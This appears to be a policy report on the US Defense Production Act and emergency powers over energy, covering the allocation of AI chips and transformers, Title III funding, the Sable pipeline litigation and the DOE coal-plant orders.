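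The March 2026 order shows how broadly the Energy Department interprets its authority. The department's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) directed Sable Offshore to start moving oil immediately through a pipeline in California. The company had complained that state agencies were blocking it. The order also directed Sable's customers to use the pipeline, up to its capacity, instead of trucks or ships. In its announcement, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026), the department blamed California's policies for leaving the region and US forces dependent on foreign oil.

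This allocation was unusual because the department was mainly trying to get an idle facility running over a state's opposition, and there was little to divide among competing users. The Energy Secretary made the required findings in one long sentence and set no end date, though Commerce's rules would have required one.

Part of the energy power would survive if the DPA expires on 11 December 2026. A 1975 law preserves section 101(c) as it stood that year, when it covered materials and equipment but not services, which Congress added in 1991. After a lapse, the Energy Department could probably still allocate transformers, but it would have weaker grounds for an order about pipeline transportation.

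In 1978, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, described a plan for the Commerce Department to run energy and military allocations through one system to keep them from conflicting. That arrangement may now be ending. If the Energy Department has gained authority over some grid equipment, it could direct a manufacturer to build transformers for utilities while Commerce directed the same plant to build them for a military base. The statute requires the President to coordinate the two powers but does not specify which order takes priority.

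### The ban on hoarding

Section 102, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, restricts buyers. Once the President designates a material as scarce and publishes the designation, nobody may accumulate more of it than their business or household reasonably needs, or stockpile it for resale above the prevailing market price. The President can attach conditions, which might include a limit on how many months' supply a company may keep.

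It would be hard to say how large a stockpile of AI chips is reasonable. A cloud company with 50,000 chips in a warehouse might be hoarding them or waiting for a utility to connect its new data center. The resale rule is also weak in a shortage, because a speculator can wait for the market price to rise and then sell at that price.

The government would need an allocation or a requisition to move existing stock to someone else, because a designation does not do that. The maximum fine for hoarding is $10,000, the same as for disobeying a rated order, and H.R. 7688 would raise it to $100,000.

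### Why wartime ratings gave way to allotments

During the Second World War, the United States first tried to manage shortages with priority ratings. By 1942, the Army and Navy had given high ratings to so many orders that the ratings no longer showed which to fill first. Every procurement officer had good reason to ask for the highest rating available, and the official who granted it gave up nothing by agreeing. Officials responded by adding new grades above the old ones, from AA-4 up to AA-1, with AAA for emergencies, but this did not increase the supply of steel. If a mill can make 100 tons a month and has top-rated orders for 150, the rating does not show which 50 tons to leave out.

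In November 1942, the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, announced a different system called the Controlled Materials Plan. It was fully in force by July 1943. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum, because almost every weapon needed at least one of them and a factory that couldn't get the metal had little use for the other parts.

Each quarter, the Army, the Navy and other claimant agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave every agency a fixed amount. The agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed some on to subcontractors. A company then had to cite its allotment when it ordered metal from a mill, a bit like writing a check against a bank balance. If the Army wanted steel for more tanks, it had to give up something else or persuade the board to take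 steel from another agency. Ratings were still used, but mainly to decide which deliveries came first. The Truman administration brought the plan back in 1951 for the Korean War, using its new powers under the DPA.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, shows what a very high priority rating can do when few programs have it. In the summer of 1942 the project had a rating of AA-3, too low to get scarce equipment quickly. In September its new head, Leslie Groves, asked Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, for authority to use the higher AAA rating whenever necessary. Nelson refused at first, then gave in when Groves threatened to go to the President.

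Groves had promised to use the AAA priority rating sparingly, so it did not help with routine purchases, and the Manhattan Project did not get a general AA-1 rating until July 1944. Copper was scarce even for projects with the highest rating, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in place of copper in its electromagnets.

A government AI project with a DX rating might do well for the same reason, provided that few other chip buyers had one. If the military, the intelligence agencies and several favored developers all got DX ratings, officials would face the same problem as in 1942 and would need to set quantities.

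### What officials would need to know about AI chips

To run an allotment, officials have to match the amounts they promise to the amounts that exist. To do this for AI chips, they would need a lot of information now spread among manufacturers, cloud companies and utilities.

| What officials would need to know | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| How many working chips of each model factories will finish in the quarter | Allotments exceed the supply, and buyers compete for chips just as they did under ratings. |
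| How much memory and packaging capacity each model needs | Buyers have allotments for chips that nobody can finish. |
| Which customers have placed the same order with several suppliers | Officials overestimate demand. |
| When each data center will have power | Chips sit in buildings that cannot run them. |
| How many chips each company already has and how heavily it uses them | Companies with spare capacity get more. |

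Suppose officials allot all 100,000 chips from the hypothetical packaging line, but the line gets only enough high-bandwidth memory for 80,000. A fifth of the allotments could not be filled. Officials could instead allot the memory and leave buyers to arrange the rest, as wartime planners did with metal in 1943. That metal came largely from American mills, but most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so officials could allot only what reached the United States.

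Chips are also harder to allocate by quantity than metal. One ton of copper is much like another, but a new AI chip may do several times the work of an older one, and the two may not run the same software equally well. If the government allotted chips by number, two agencies could receive the same number and end up with very different amounts of compute.

A data center can switch its chips from a military project to a commercial one within hours, whereas steel built into a ship stayed there. Officials who allocated chips might therefore not know how they were being used a week later unless the operator kept records and let someone check them.

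Judging how many chips each program needed would be harder still. A wartime planner could calculate the steel for a thousand tanks from a parts list, but an AI developer's estimate of the compute for its next model depends on unfinished research. The developer also has a strong incentive to ask for too much.

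## Federal money to expand production of grid and chip equipment

Ratings and allocations divide up the equipment that factories already make. To expand production, the government can use Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets it share the cost or risk of a new production line. The power is broad, but Congress has provided little money to use it for anything except the pandemic, and a new line for transformers or chips takes years to build.

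### From a finding to a factory

Only the President can make the determination that starts the process for purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under section 303. Loans and loan guarantees are easier because the head of the lending agency can make the finding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Before using section 303, the President or the agency must tell Congress's banking committees in writing which industrial shortfall it wants to fix. Loans or guarantees totaling more than $50 million require a further written notice, while purchases and subsidies above that amount for a single shortfall require an act of Congress. The limit applies to the total, so an agency cannot avoid it by splitting a large award into smaller ones.

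Fifty million dollars would cover only a small part of the cost of a major new factory in this industry. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy estimated that a new factory for large transformers in Virginia would cost $457 million.

Presidents therefore often use the waiver. It lets them skip the determination, the notice and the act of Congress during a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability". Joe Biden used it for several supply chains in February 2023, and Donald Trump used it for energy in April 2026. H.R. 7688 would abolish the waiver.

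The agency then chooses how to help.

| Tool | What the government does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends the company money | A steelmaker borrows to add a line for the electrical steel in transformer cores. |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the company cannot | A bank finances a circuit breaker plant that it had thought too risky. |
| Purchase | Buys the product | The Energy Department buys 20 spare transformers. |
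| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy future output on agreed terms | The department agrees to take transformers that nobody else orders. |
| Subsidy | Pays part of the company's costs | A substrate maker gets a third of the price of its new machines. |
| Government-owned equipment | Installs its own machines in a private plant | A packaging company runs bonding machines that belong to the Department of Defense. |

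A purchase commitment suits a manufacturer that has plenty of orders but doubts they will last. Suppose a company could build a line for 100 large transformers a year, but fears that the AI boom will end before the line has paid for itself. The Energy Department could promise to buy up to 40 a year for five years, at $5 million each, if other customers do not want them. The department would buy nothing if demand held up, but would owe as much as $1 billion (40 × 5 × $5 million) if demand collapsed. It would probably have to reserve money for the worst case when it signed, which may be one reason agencies make so few of these promises.

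An appropriation can support more in loans than in grants, because an agency sets aside only the loss it expects on a loan. The June draft of the defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for example, would provide $216 million for a separate Pentagon credit program, enough to support up to $2.16 billion in loans. But the borrower has to repay, so a loan does little for a factory that would lose money even with cheap credit.

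The government has also started buying shares. In July 2025, the Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, which does not explicitly mention equity. The government could take a stake in a transformer maker or a chip packager the same way, but a challenger could reasonably argue that Congress never authorized such purchases.

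An agency obligates money, or legally commits it, when it signs an award. At the end of each fiscal year, the DPA Fund can keep no more than $750 million in unobligated money, not counting money appropriated that year, and any excess returns to the Treasury. If Congress put $5 billion into the fund in fiscal 2027, officials would have to obligate at least $4.25 billion by the end of fiscal 2028, unless the appropriation made an exception. This deadline favors projects that are ready to start, which new chip factories seldom are.

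### The five energy determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, Trump signed five determinations for the Energy Department, covering coal and baseload power, grid equipment, petroleum, natural gas, and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". In each, he made the findings that section 303 calls for but also waived the section's requirements.

Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that, as a result, the Energy Department does not need separate findings, market studies or notices under section 303 for each award and does not have to observe the section's waiting periods. The department still has to follow conditions in other laws, including those attached to the money it spends.

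The infrastructure determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), lists engineering, site acquisition and preparation, permitting, financing for early-stage risks, domestic manufacturing capacity and "enabling infrastructure". It does not mention data centers, so accounts that say it covers them, such as Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), go too far.

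That last phrase ends a list of things needed to build energy projects, so it more naturally means an access road or a substation than a data center, though a lawyer might argue that it covers both. A gas plant next to a data center would fit much better, because it is itself energy infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists calls this determination a catch-all but expects the administration to leave out wind and solar.

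The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), which covers coal, cites AI as a reason for spending the money. It argues that without enough coal power the country will lack stable electricity for military bases, industry and "the high-energy demands of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The aid can go to mines, railways, terminals, fuel stockpiles and work to extend the lives of power plants.

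Data center developers probably have the most to gain from the grid determination. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, substations, transmission lines and electrical core steel, as well as manufacturing tools. A company needs special permission to use a priority rating to buy production machines, but under this determination the Energy Department could help pay for them.

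None of the five determinations came with money. Analysts and trade groups told S&P Global (2026) that the effects on industry were uncertain and open to legal challenge. A future President can also revoke the determinations, which is a risk for a company planning a factory that will take ten years or more to pay for itself.

### Where the money went

Since fiscal 2020, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act, but $11 billion of that came in two pandemic laws. Most of the money for energy comes from the $1 billion in the July 2025 budget law, which agencies can spend until 30 September 2027. The law contains no further instructions because its drafters wanted to stay within the Senate's budget rules.

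Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the administration had announced by 22 October.

| Project | Amount | Possible benefit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants in several states | Up to $425 million | Keeps existing power plants available |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | None that is obvious |
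| Appalachian Power transmission upgrade in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | Adds about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in two years |
| Constitution Pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | Could bring more gas to power plants |
| Delek oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | Not announced | Little, since the refinery makes fuel for transport |

The four stated amounts total up to $592 million, including $500 million for coal. None of the listed projects is a factory for transformers, circuit breakers or chips. The transmission upgrade is the most directly useful for data centers, but a single large AI campus can need a gigawatt, more than three times the capacity the upgrade adds.

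It is unclear how much of the $1 billion is left. The Federation of American Scientists thought some of it might have gone to MP Materials. If the whole $400 million investment came from this appropriation, the projects in the table would use nearly all the rest. The refinery announcement suggests that officials still had money to spend. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration expected its refinery money to raise output and lower fuel prices, and that experts were skeptical.

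The Energy Department has larger sources of money outside the Defense Production Act. Congress gave it $375 million in fiscal 2026 to strengthen the supply chain for transformers and other grid components. The Federation thinks the department could use that money to plan work under the grid determination, but probably not to make Title III awards. The department's much larger loan program backed a $1.6 billion grid upgrade by American Electric Power. That amount is 32 times the most that a project by its subsidiary Appalachian Power can get from Title III.

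### The charge of electoral favoritism

Roll Call argues that the administration has used the law as "a piggy bank of sorts" for projects that it and Republican lawmakers favor, several of them in places with close races in the November 2026 midterms. Representative Mike Lawler, who was in a toss-up race in New York, joined two Cabinet secretaries to announce the pipeline money about two weeks before the election. Representative John McGuire, whose seat looked potentially vulnerable, attended the announcement of the Virginia transmission project. Vice President JD Vance announced the refinery expansion in Texas while campaigning for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for an open Senate seat.

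The administration gives other reasons, saying the projects will make energy supplies more secure and lower prices. It also cites the April determinations that gas capacity and grid equipment are essential to the national defense. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the coal money as a way to strengthen "strategic supply chains".

The timing of the October events is hard to attribute to chance, but it is better evidence of how the administration announced the awards than of how it chose them. The two coal awards, by far the largest, date from June, and all the projects fit an energy policy that the administration had promoted since January 2025. To show favoritism in the selection, one would want to know which applicants the department rejected and whether their projects would have added more power per dollar.

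The waivers make that harder to find out. Without them, officials would have had to explain to Congress why they needed section 303 for each shortfall and, above $50 million, get its approval. H.R. 7688 would create a public database of actions under the law and bar Title III aid to companies in which the President, the Vice President, senior officials who oversee the law, or their close relatives own at least 20 percent. The ownership rule would prevent self-dealing through those companies, but it would not prohibit an award timed to help a candidate.

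Grabow's objection to presidents choosing which industries to support applies to both parties. The Biden administration's choice of heat pumps for its own Title III program is a fair example.

### The $30.4 billion request

For fiscal 2027, the Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided the year before. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The Pentagon could transfer some of the money to the Energy Department, as it has done with other agencies.

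Nearly all of it, about $30 billion, depended on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. The money was part of a $350 billion military package that Republicans never agreed on. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, reported that the House had adopted a budget resolution by a two-vote margin, with only $60 billion for defense. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterms. On 12 November, Trump demanded that senators move the package immediately, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, wrote that it was unclear whether Republicans had the votes.

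A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Republicans lose the use of reconciliation in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

The regular spending bills provide far less. The House draft from June has $552.8 million for purchases under the Defense Production Act, which would be a large increase over fiscal 2026 but is less than 2 percent of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had sought through reconciliation. Munitions, missile defense, drones and fighter aircraft are among the main uses. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,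 2027*, the committee argues that the military needs steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not be enough.

The senators' point also applies to factories. A transformer maker deciding whether to build a new plant would prefer federal funding of $500 million a year for five years to a single payment that officials must rush to commit.

By 8 December 2026, Congress had not finished either bill. The stopgap law in force until 11 December holds most spending at the previous year's level, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Pentagon cannot use stopgap money to start new production. The $1 billion from 2025 does not depend on the stopgap, and agencies can keep it until September 2027. But if the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December, they will have no authority to make new Title III awards with it.

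### Circuit boards and chip packaging in 2023

The April 2026 determinations do not cover chips. The nearest precedent is a determination Biden signed in March 2023 for advanced packaging and printed circuit boards, which connect chips to the rest of a server. By then, the United States made about 4 percent of the world's circuit boards, down from more than a quarter in 2000.

The Department of Defense then awarded $39.9 million to Calumet Electronics in Michigan and $46.2 million to GreenSource Fabrication in New Hampshire to expand production of advanced boards and substrates.

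The awards gave the Pentagon domestic suppliers for parts that it had trouble buying at home, but at about $86 million in total, they were too small to change the supply of AI chips. By comparison, Amkor, a chip-packaging company, expects to spend $7 billion on its new site in Arizona. There also seems to be no public count of the extra boards and substrates, so it is hard to tell how much the awards added to output. For large chip projects, the government has relied on the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives.

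A new determination on packaging or substrates could still be useful. Some companies that make substrates, specialty chemicals or parts for chipmaking tools are small enough that $40 million would pay for a real expansion. Packagers need substrates to finish chips, so a shortage would limit output no matter how much has been spent on the chip factory.

### Award times and building times

The government can make a Title III award fairly quickly. In 2026, the Energy Department announced its coal projects about two months after the determinations and its pipeline and transmission projects after six. Biden's program was slower. He signed determinations on heat pumps, transformers and other energy equipment in June 2022, and Congress provided money that August, but the first heat pump awards came in November 2023, 17 months after he signed. The transformer determination appears to have led to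 no awards.

The equipment takes much longer.

| Item | Approximate time, as of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 2 to 4 years from order to delivery |
| Large gas turbine | 4 to 7 years from a new order to delivery |
| New transformer factory | 2 to 3 years from announcement to opening |
| New advanced chip factory | About 3.5 years from the start of construction to volume production, at TSMC's first Arizona plant |

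If the Energy Department awards money for a new transformer factory in March 2027 and the company starts at once, the factory might open in late 2029. It would then need more time to train workers and reach full output. Taking 17 months to choose the company instead of six would add a serious delay of almost a year, but even with an instant award, the factory would not produce a transformer before 2029.

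Existing plants can respond sooner than new ones. A manufacturer that has space in its building and lacks only a winding machine or a test bay might raise output within a year or so. Equipping such plants is probably the best use of a small Title III budget. Government-owned equipment would suit this purpose well, because the company gets the machine without risking its own money on how long the boom will last, and the government can move the machine elsewhere if the company no longer needs it.

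Gas turbines are a harder case. The few companies that make large ones have full order books and can raise money easily, so a grant might only pay them for what they already plan to do. They have held back from expanding partly for fear of repeating the early 2000s, when orders collapsed after a building boom and left them with factories they did not need. A purchase commitment would address that fear. But large turbines cost tens of millions of dollars each, and a promise to buy even 20 could require more money than the House draft provides for the whole Defense Production Act in 2027.

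## Emergency powers over permits and electricity

The DPA contains no general waiver of environmental, zoning or utility law, so a developer can have its chips, transformers and money in place and still lack permission to build.

The federal government has looked for other ways around these obstacles. In 2026, the Energy Department used a DPA order to restart an oil pipeline that California had blocked. It has also used an older law, the Federal Power Act, to stop power plants from closing. Each led to a major court ruling in 2026, one for the government and one against it.

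### Who approves a data center and its power supply

| Approval | Who decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, site plan and building permits | City or county | Local |
| Water and sewer service | Local utility, often with a state agency for large withdrawals | Local and state |
| Air permit for backup generators or gas turbines | State or local air agency, usually applying the federal Clean Air Act | State or local |
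| Permit to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers, with a state certification of water quality | Federal and state |
| Review under the National Environmental Policy Act | Any federal agency that provides a major permit, land or substantial money | Federal |
| Electricity service and rates | Utility, usually under a state commission's rules | Mostly state |
| Site for a new power plant | State siting board or utility commission, often with the county | State and local |
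| Power plant's connection to the regional grid | Grid operator, under federal rules in most of the country | Mostly federal |
| New transmission line | Utility commission of each state it crosses | Mostly state |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Federal |

A developer that builds on private land, avoids wetlands and buys its power from the local utility may not need a permit from any federal agency. Shortening federal reviews does little for such a project. The county can still refuse to rezone the land, and the utility can still take years to connect the project to the grid.

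Even when standards are federal, local officials often apply them. In July 2025, the county health department in Memphis issued xAI a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its data center, about a year after the company began using turbines there.

### The Sable pipeline order

Sable Offshore owns an oil field off Santa Barbara and the pipelines that serve it. The onshore line had been idle since 2015, when it spilled more than 120,000 gallons of oil. Under a 2020 consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces, any restart needed the state fire marshal's approval. Sable also needed approvals from other state agencies. In December 2025, Sable asked the Energy Department to order it to pump oil.

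The Justice Department supplied the legal argument ten days before the order. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) starts from the Constitution's rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An order has the force of federal law if Congress authorized the President to issue it, even if Congress did not mention state law.

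The office reads that power broadly. Section 101(a) of the DPA lets the President allocate "services", which the Act defines to include any effort needed to produce an industrial resource. The office concludes that the President can therefore order a company to produce something, as well as divide up existing supplies. It finds similar authority in section 101(c), a separate energy power that does not require a national defense finding.

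The last step uses section 707, which protects suppliers from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed. The office reads the section's ban on "damages or penalties" as protection from state fines too. On that reading, a company that obeyed the order could ignore a conflicting permit rule.

Under the opinion, a company that can obey both the order and state law may have to do so, and a merely possible conflict between them is not enough to override state law. The office accepted Sable's account of the facts without verifying it.

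Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on 13 March 2026, and Sable restarted the pipeline the next day. California sued, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) argues that the DPA does not displace a state's safety laws or property rights, or existing court orders. Part of the pipeline crosses a state park, where California says Sable has no valid easement.

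California also disputes the order's finding of scarcity. It says the country has no shortage of crude oil and that Sable's platforms would produce at most 50,000 barrels a day. That is about 0.4 percent of US output.

California's argument that the Act does not mention state law is not decisive, because federal laws often override state laws without mentioning them. Its better argument is that Congress did not mean "allocate" to cover telling a pipeline company to operate without permits, which is very different from telling it whose oil to carry first.

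### Conflicting rulings on the pipeline

The first rulings favored California. On 17 April, the Santa Barbara Superior Court held that the DPA order did not cancel its injunction against operating the pipeline without state approval. The Governor of California (2026) called the decision a rebuke of the Trump administration, but oil had already been flowing for a month, and the Miami Herald reported that the practical effect was unclear. In June, a state appeals court upheld a separate injunction that the California Coastal Commission had obtained against work on the pipeline (Green, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds California Coastal Commission Injunction Against Sable*).

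The closest parallel to a county blocking a data center is a July ruling against Sable, which had sued Santa Barbara County for denying it permits (Green, 2026, *County Permit Denial Did Not Violate Sable's Rights, Judge Rules*). Federal judge Dolly Gee found that Sable could not claim the denials kept it from complying with the DPA order, because it had not identified any contracts that would have to give way to those the order prioritized. She did not decide whether a DPA order can override local permits in general.

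On 19 August, another federal judge in the same district, Stephen Wilson, accepted most of the government's argument. He held that the DPA implicitly lets the President override state law. He wrote that letting states use their own laws as "de facto vetoes" would "neuter the force of the act", as quoted by Legal Newsline. He refused to stop the pipeline and barred California's parks department from suing to stop Sable from operating it under the order.

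Wilson still fined Sable $1.449 million for violating the consent decree, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*. The Office of Legal Counsel had argued that section 707 would protect the company from that kind of penalty. Wilson also rewrote the decree to replace the fire marshal with a federal pipeline agency, while keeping the substance of some state safety requirements.

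The order has so far led to little oil production. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations* reported output of about 6,000 barrels a day from six wells, compared with the 50,000 the company eventually expects.

California appealed the day after Wilson's ruling, and the Ninth Circuit's docket listed no decision by mid-November. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that legal experts could not recall a federal appeals court ever deciding whether the DPA can override state regulation of energy projects. In September, conservation groups separately challenged a federal permit that waives some safety rules for the pipeline, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over Sable's restart of oil production* (2026).

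### What the argument would mean for a blocked data center

*New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, suggests that the Justice Department's reasoning could reach obstacles to energy production and siting well beyond this pipeline. Suppose a developer wants to build an AI campus with its own gas plant, but the county refuses to rezone the land and the state refuses to approve the plant.

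The Energy Secretary could try to use section 101(c) for the gas plant, as he did for Sable. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Wilson, an order to build and run the plant might override the state's siting law.

For the data center itself, the government would need to use section 101(a) and make a national defense finding, which would be easier if the military had ordered computing from the campus. The Act defines services to include work needed for "the construction of facilities", which would help the government argue that it can order new buildings. But Sable already had a pipeline, and the legal case for ordering a company to build something new is less tested.

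Judge Gee's ruling suggests that a vague order would not be enough. The developer would probably need to point to a specific contract that it could not perform without the rezoning.

Federal requirements would also remain. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Goldberg that states keep their permitting powers under federal laws such as the Clean Water Act. The same reasoning should apply to state-issued air permits under the Clean Air Act. A developer might invoke section 707 against penalties for breaking those federal rules, but that would stretch the argument further.

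Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, the federal government also cannot order local officials to carry out a federal program, though it may override a local ban. A DPA order might therefore free the developer from the zoning rule without making the county extend a water main to the site.

Lenders would worry about the appeal because Section 707 does not guarantee that a company can keep operating if a court strikes down the order, though it does protect the company from liability for what it did under that order. Sable needed only one day to restart its pipeline, but a developer would spend billions of dollars over about two years before earning anything, and the legal question would be open for much of that time.

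### How a Section 202(c) order works

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department direct authority over electricity. The department can use this authority during a war, or when it determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines or fuel, or "other causes". It can act without a hearing, either at a utility's request or on its own.

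In an emergency, the Department of Energy can order a company to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, or to temporarily connect facilities. Before 2025, the department mostly used these orders for short crises such as storms and heat waves, often at a grid operator's request.

The 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with an environmental law, which include most orders to run a coal plant. The department can renew such an order for up to 90 days at a time, and the statute does not cap the number of renewals. For each renewal, the department must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental issue and generally adopt the conditions that agency considers necessary.

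The plant may run only during the hours needed to meet the emergency, and it must follow environmental rules as far as practicable. If obeying the order makes breaking a rule unavoidable, the law does not count it as a violation. The DPA has no explicit waiver of this kind.

The companies involved can agree on who pays. If they don't, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets the terms. Customers, rather than taxpayers, normally cover the cost through their electricity bills.

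The department would probably struggle to justify using Section 202(c) to connect a data center that has waited years for power, although the words "temporary connections" and "delivery" might seem to allow it. A company's long wait for service is hard to call an emergency, and a data center needs a permanent supply. An order would also not create the missing power plant or substation.

### Keeping old power plants open

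The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which can produce about 1,400 megawatts, was due to close on 31 May 2025. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), its owner, the state utility commission and the regional grid operator had spent years preparing for the closure and had arranged replacement power. Eight days before the planned closure, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay available. Sidley's *Department of Energy Blocks Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Plant* (2025) describes that order and a second one, issued a week later, for oil and gas units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania.

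The department then issued orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. At one point in early 2026, Utility Dive counted six plants under such orders, with a total capacity of about 4,300 megawatts. The department had replaced every order that expired. By May 2026, it had issued its fifth order for Campbell, which ran until 16 August, according to a filing by the Michigan Attorney General.

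The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) defends the department's finding that an emergency existed in parts of the Midwest. The department argues that there is a shortage of power plants as demand rises, partly because of data centers. In principle, the 4,300 megawatts covered by the orders could supply four very large AI campuses. But these plants already existed, so the orders prevent a loss of capacity without adding supply. Where a utility has already built a replacement, the old plant provides extra reserve.

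Keeping the Campbell plant in reserve is expensive. Public interest organizations challenging a later Campbell order cited a loss of $615,000 a day from the October 2025 financial report of the plant's owner, Consumers Energy. In May 2026, the company's lawyer told a court that the net cost so far was $43 million, Canary Media reported. That equals only about 70 days of losses at the earlier rate. The plant may have earned more when winter raised electricity prices, or the two figures may count different costs. Michigan's estimate was much higher than $43 million.

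Federal regulators let Consumers spread the cost of the first order across utilities in the northern and central parts of the regional grid, so customers in other states help pay for a plant that Michigan had agreed to close. The company had expected its closure plan to save customers $600 million through 2040.

### The ruling against the Campbell order

Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists the plants whose orders led to petitions in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court heard the Campbell case in May 2026. Michigan and environmental groups argued that Section 202(c) is for imminent emergencies with no other solution. "Waiting for Blackouts", the installment of Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* on the hearing, cites the statute's wording, which lets the Secretary act whenever he "determines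 that an emergency exists".

On 11 September, the judges unanimously struck down the department's first Campbell order (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). They wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

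In October, the department asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the judges had wrongly read Section 202(c) to require deference to state decisions, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The court refused, Howland (2026) reported on 8 December in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. The department can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

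The first Campbell order had expired more than a year before the court struck it down, so the ruling did not by itself close the plant. A challenger must ask the department to reconsider before going to court. The case took almost 16 months from the order to the ruling, long enough for five 90-day periods. An agency can therefore get much of what it wanted even if it loses.

Even so, the decision weakens the other coal plant orders, because the same court has to apply it to them. It also makes Section 202(c) a poor basis for an AI power policy. If a plant's planned closure and a forecast of rising demand do not amount to an emergency, the department will struggle to keep old plants open for data centers that don't exist yet.

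### Backup generators in the January 2026 storm

The Energy Department's orders during a severe winter storm in January 2026 were much closer to the traditional use of Section 202(c). The department authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort before blackouts. It issued similar orders for PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centers, and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. The department estimated that the country had more than 35,000 megawatts of unused backup generation.

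Most of these generators burn diesel, and air permits usually restrict how long they may run while the site still has grid power. The orders lifted those limits for a few days. A data center can help without sending electricity to the grid. If a 300-megawatt campus switches to its own generators, the grid has 300 megawatts more for homes and hospitals.

In this case, the government used an emergency power to take grid electricity from AI companies for the benefit of other customers. A brief switch to generators need not interrupt the companies' work if the generators perform well, but a longer one would use a lot of fuel and cause considerable local pollution. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring many new large users to cut their demand during a grid emergency, so developers there have to plan for such cuts anyway.

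### The national energy emergency

In January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use any emergency procedures available under existing laws. The declaration did not suspend environmental law. It defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar power.

The Interior Department responded in April 2025 with much shorter environmental reviews. It set a target of 14 days for an assessment, which it said could take up to a year, and about 28 days for a full impact statement, which could take two years. In May, it finished reviewing the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days.

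A uranium mine does not help a data center soon, however, because operators still have to develop the mine and process the uranium, and a reactor has to be available to use it. A new gas plant on private land would usually need no Interior Department review. The shorter review process is more useful for a geothermal plant on federal land, which could supply a data center directly.

Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that there was no real emergency and that agencies were skipping legally required reviews. Opponents can also challenge individual approvals, though this became harder the same month, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews. An 11-day review may still be easier to challenge than an 11-month one if officials overlooked something important.

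### The July 2025 order on data center permits

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed in July 2025, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power lines, gas turbines, chips and other equipment that support them. It relies on powers that agencies already had, so it cannot cancel a zoning rule or a state air permit.

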